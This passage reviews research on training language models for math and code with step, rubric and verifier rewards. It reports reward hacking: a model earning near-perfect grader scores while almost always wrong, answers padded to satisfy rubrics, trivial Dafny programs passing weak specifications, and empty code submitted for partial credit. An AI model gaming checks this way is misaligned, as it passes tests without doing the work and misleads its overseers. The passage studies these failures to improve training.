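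Uesato and colleagues also trained a reward model to predict whether a solution's final answer was right. Its predictions matched human labels for the steps 85 percent of the time, but the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77 percent of the time. This is probably because recognising a faulty step is easier than working out the answer. A language model trained on the solutions this reward model ranked highest had a faulty-step rate of 5.5 percent, compared with 12.4 percent for a model trained directly on right answers. The reward model chose the final solutions in both cases.

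Better steps did not clearly help on unfamiliar problems. On a set of pre-algebra problems, every version got 60 to 70 percent of the answers wrong, with no visible trend by type of feedback.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) used far more feedback, about 800,000 human labels for individual steps. They trained a reward model to estimate the probability that each step is correct, and scored each solution by multiplying these probabilities. Selecting the highest-scoring of many solutions to each problem gave the right answer for 78.2 percent of 500 competition problems. On recent science and mathematics exams, this method got 72.9 percent right, compared with 63.8 percent using a reward model trained on final answers.

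Step labels also did better in a smaller experiment in which both kinds of reward model trained on the same solutions. Lightman and colleagues suggest that Uesato and colleagues saw little difference in accuracy because they had too few step labels. But Lightman and colleagues never used either reward model to train the model that wrote the solutions, and they scored only final answers. Their results show that step labels help select right answers, but not that they reduce reasoning errors or change how a model solves problems.

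### Six ways to be right for the wrong reason

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined the flaws in reasoning that remain after training with an outcome reward. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 200 steps with a reward for right final answers. Four annotators then reviewed its four solutions to each of 170 problems and sorted the unsound solutions with right answers into six kinds.

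| Kind | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Overgeneralisation | tests *n* = 1, 2 and 3, then concludes that a rule always holds | 21 |
| Irrelevant error | finds −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |
| Neglected condition | divides by *x* without checking that *x* isn't zero | 34 |
| Unverified assumption | assumes that the largest triangle is equilateral, which happens to be true | 18 |
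| Numerical coincidence | finds 9/20 instead of 7/22 when the question asks for numerator plus denominator | 22 |
| Miracle step | gets −827 from a wrong equation, then continues with 73, the right answer | 21 |

A miracle step is more serious than a neglected condition, because it means the written working did not produce the answer. A model that neglects a condition may still have used a good method.

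To find out where such answers come from, Mang and colleagues made the model answer without reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers. The right answer was among them for 83 percent of the problems with miracle steps and 63 percent of those with other unsound solutions. Blind guessing can't explain this, because 64 random guesses on AIME, one of the four benchmarks, would include the right answer only 6.4 percent of the time, and the model's rate was at least 33 percent on every benchmark.

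Mang and colleagues consider memorisation a likely cause, but they acknowledge the evidence is only correlational. The model could also narrow down the answer with internal heuristics, like those in the arithmetic circuits. Its 64 candidates were specific to each problem, which fits either explanation. The comparison between 83 and 63 percent may involve few problems, since the annotators found only 21 miracle steps.

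### The rubric reward

Mang and colleagues then replaced the outcome reward with a score for the whole solution. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a ten-point rubric for each training problem. The rubrics covered things like checking conditions and justifying each step, and they had to allow any valid method. Gemini scored sample solutions against the rubrics, and the researchers trained a small model to predict those scores. They then used its predictions as the reward in an otherwise identical training run.

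The main measure, Verified Pass@1024, is like Wen and colleagues' CoT-Pass@K, with 1,024 attempts per problem and Gemini judging the reasoning. On AIME 2024, it rose from 26.7 percent (8 of the 30 problems) with the outcome reward to 62.6 percent (about 19) with the rubric reward.

Mang and colleagues used Gemini to write the rubrics, supply the scores and judge the results, so the measure might favour the rubric-trained model. To check this, they had people judge solutions from both models that reached the right answer.

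| | Outcome reward | Rubric reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers checked | 403 | 457 |
| Sound according to people | 251 (62%) | 304 (67%) |
| Sound according to Gemini | 218 (54%) | 253 (55%) |

Gemini's grading was not biased towards the rubric-trained model on these solutions. It rejected 17 percent of that model's sound solutions and 16 percent of the other model's, and it accepted fewer of the rubric-trained model's unsound ones. But people found only a small difference in how often a right answer had sound reasoning, and that difference, 67 against 62 percent, could be due to chance. The gain in Verified Pass@1024 is much larger partly because a model needs only one acceptable solution in 1,024 attempts.

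The reported fall in miracle steps, from 175 to 50, is harder to interpret because the count excludes every solution that Gemini gave a full rubric score. A model trained to earn high rubric scores is likely to have more of its remaining flaws excluded.

The rubrics also target the same six kinds of flaw that Gemini looked for as a judge. A model can satisfy both the rubrics and the judge by writing "*x* isn't zero" before it divides, without changing its method. But the rubric-trained model also did better on all four benchmarks when only final answers counted, a measure that doesn't involve a judge of reasoning. The experiment is good evidence that the rubric reward helped, but Mang and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't tell whether the benefit came from grading the reasoning or from Gemini's knowledge of the problems.

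### Steps that don't produce the answer

Even sound written steps may have little to do with how the model gets its answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) introduces two measures to study this.

The first, causal importance of reasoning (CIR), measures how much the answer depends on the written reasoning. The researchers cut the reasoning off after *k* of its *T* tokens, make the model answer immediately, and record the probability *p*ₖ of its original answer. Then

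CIR = (1/*T*) × the sum of JS(*p*ₖ, *p*_T) for *k* = 1 to *T*

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. If the probability is already 0.9 after the first token and stays there, CIR is zero. If it is 0.1 for the first half of the reasoning and 0.9 for the second, CIR is about 0.18 with natural logarithms.

The second measure, sufficiency of reasoning (SR), shows whether another model can get an answer from the reasoning alone. The researchers delete the answer from the reasoning and have GPT-4o-mini use what remains to answer twice, once with the original question and once without it. SR is 1 if the two answers agree and 0 if they don't. A low SR can mean that the reasoning is vague or that it doesn't restate the details of the problem.

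Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with outcome rewards on 40 types of puzzles and math problems. CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR on 17. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. On 18 tasks, CIR ended below 0.1, so the model's answer was mostly fixed before it wrote the reasoning.

The researchers also trained the model to answer without reasoning. On tasks where CIR and SR had both ended below 0.15, writing out the reasoning didn't help, and the version without it was about 5 points more accurate on average. On tasks where at least one measure ended high, the version with reasoning was 18 points more accurate.

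Low CIR doesn't imply that the model uses a heuristic, because a network can carry out an exact method internally, as Nanda and colleagues' network for modular addition does. But if the text has little influence on the answer, a process reward may improve the text without changing the method.

Yu and colleagues tested two remedies. In one, they trained the model on reasoning written by o3-mini, a stronger model, before using the outcome reward. They tested this on eight tasks with CIR and SR close to zero. With 64 examples, CIR ended at about 0.4 instead of 0.05, and SR at about 0.65 instead of less than 0.1. With the larger sets of examples, accuracy rose from about 30 percent to between 50 and 63 percent. This suggests that the model had rarely produced useful reasoning that the reward could strengthen.

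The other remedy, which needs no examples, adds either CIR or SR to the outcome reward. Raising one generally raised the other, while accuracy stayed about the same. A model could raise SR by repeating the question in its reasoning, but the gains remained when the researchers removed such repetition before measuring. Neither reward reliably helped on tasks that the model almost never solved.

### High scores for poor solutions

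Step labels take a lot of work to produce. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) reports that solutions in two common benchmarks have about 7 and 13 steps on average, and each step needs its own label. Newer methods reduce this work. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a small model to find faulty steps using 3,200 solutions labelled only by outcome. The model did better than several larger ones on a standard test of this skill.

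Models can also learn to exploit a step grader. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on competition problems with a step grader as the only source of reward. The model's reward rose above 0.9 out of 1 while its accuracy stayed below 4 percent, so the grader was giving nearly perfect scores to solutions that were almost all wrong. They attribute 43 percent of the increase in reward to style. The experiment doesn't show that the model lost any ability, because a model of this size would have solved few of the problems anyway.

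In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), similar training led to answers with no reasoning steps or a single long one. Some scoring rules encourage this. If a grader multiplies the probabilities for each step, ten steps at 98 percent score 0.82, while one step at 98 percent scores 0.98. Also requiring a correct final answer would at least prevent empty solutions from earning a reward.

Rubrics have a similar weakness. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer medical and science questions. A grader checked each answer against a list of criteria for that question, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. Some runs used a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and others used a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 training steps, three leading models rechecked the criteria that the grader had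 newly marked as met.

With the weak grader, the share of these new credits that all three models rejected rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. With the stronger grader, the share stayed between 15 and 28 percent. In many of the errors, the grader gave credit to an answer that met only one of a criterion's two requirements, or that implied a claim without stating it.

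A better grader did not fully solve the problem. After medical training with the stronger grader, the three leading models preferred the trained model's answer for 85.8 percent of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answer for 78.4 percent when they did not. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and much less concise. About 90 percent of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6 percent rewarded correctness or leaving something out, so the model could raise its score by adding material.

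These results come from one training run per setting, and language models judged all the answers. The task also differs from Mang and colleagues' task, in which the answers are short and a program can check them. Researchers are testing ways to make rubrics harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out some criteria at random at each training step, and *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training.

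### Valid methods that lose marks

A process reward can also discourage a good method that the grader wrongly marks down. In Mang and colleagues' check, Gemini rejected about a sixth of the sound solutions. Training with a grader that made the same mistakes would make some valid reasoning less likely. Mang and colleagues warn that a fixed rubric grader may undervalue new methods as the model improves.

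Proof graders make related mistakes. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) describes a grader that gave almost no credit to some correct proofs because the model writing them had first tried a wrong approach. The grader also marked down a valid coordinate proof after one mislabelled point. According to *RefGrader* (2025), a grader has trouble assigning partial credit when it can't solve the problem by the method used in the proof, even if it can solve it another way. Showing the grader several reference solutions helped.

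But making graders more generous would worsen a more common error. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) found that when language models misgrade proofs, they mainly give too many points. In one case, all 16 gradings gave 7 points to a proof that a person had given 5, so averaging repeated gradings would not have helped.

### Programs with proofs

Formal verification avoids the need to judge whether reasoning looks convincing. In the programming language Dafny, a specification defines what a program must do for every permitted input, and a verifier accepts the program only if it can prove that it meets the specification. With a complete specification, a program that works only on common inputs earns no credit for being correct. Like the renaming test for train puzzles, verification checks the answer the model submits but doesn't constrain how the model finds it.

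In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 618 Dafny tasks. A program received a reward of 1 if the verifier accepted it, 0.1 if it compiled but failed verification, and 0 otherwise. Programs that changed the specification or switched off verification also received 0.

| | Training reward | Validation reward |
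|---|---|---|
| Before training | not reported | 0.022 |
| Best validation result, step 430 | 0.595 | 0.581 |
| End of training, step 500 | 0.752 | 0.539 |

Between steps 430 and 500, the training reward rose while the reward on separate tasks fell, which Tan interprets as overfitting. The credit for compiling adds at most 0.1 to the average reward, so it can't explain the whole 0.21 gap between the two rewards. The model must have passed verification more often on its training tasks than on the others.

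Some programs that passed did not solve the intended problem. One specification required only that the result be at least zero, so a program that always returned 0 passed. Another included a function that calculated the answer, and the model's program called it. Tan found these cases among five validation tasks whose outputs the training run had logged. Five tasks are too few to estimate how common such cases were.

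Tan then used a language model to filter a larger collection of tasks, keeping 1,149 whose specifications seemed faithful and not too easy. Validation reward on these tasks rose from 0.003 to 0.247, then fell to 0.097 by the end of training. Writing good specifications is skilled work. Tan cites a mathematics project in which a team of experts spent a month translating the statement of one theorem into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

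In a later experiment, a 30-billion-weight model had up to four attempts at each task and saw the verifier's error messages after each failure. The share of validation tasks it solved within four attempts rose from 5.4 to 31.1 percent. Among individual attempts, the share of programs that compiled rose from about 5 to 67 percent, but the share that passed verification rose only from 1 or 2 percent to about 10.

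The model rarely used the error messages to repair a program. Of 90 successful validation runs that Tan examined, 87 succeeded on the first attempt. In about half of the training runs whose first program failed, the model later submitted empty or nearly empty code. If such code compiled, it earned the same 0.1 reward as a serious attempt that failed verification.
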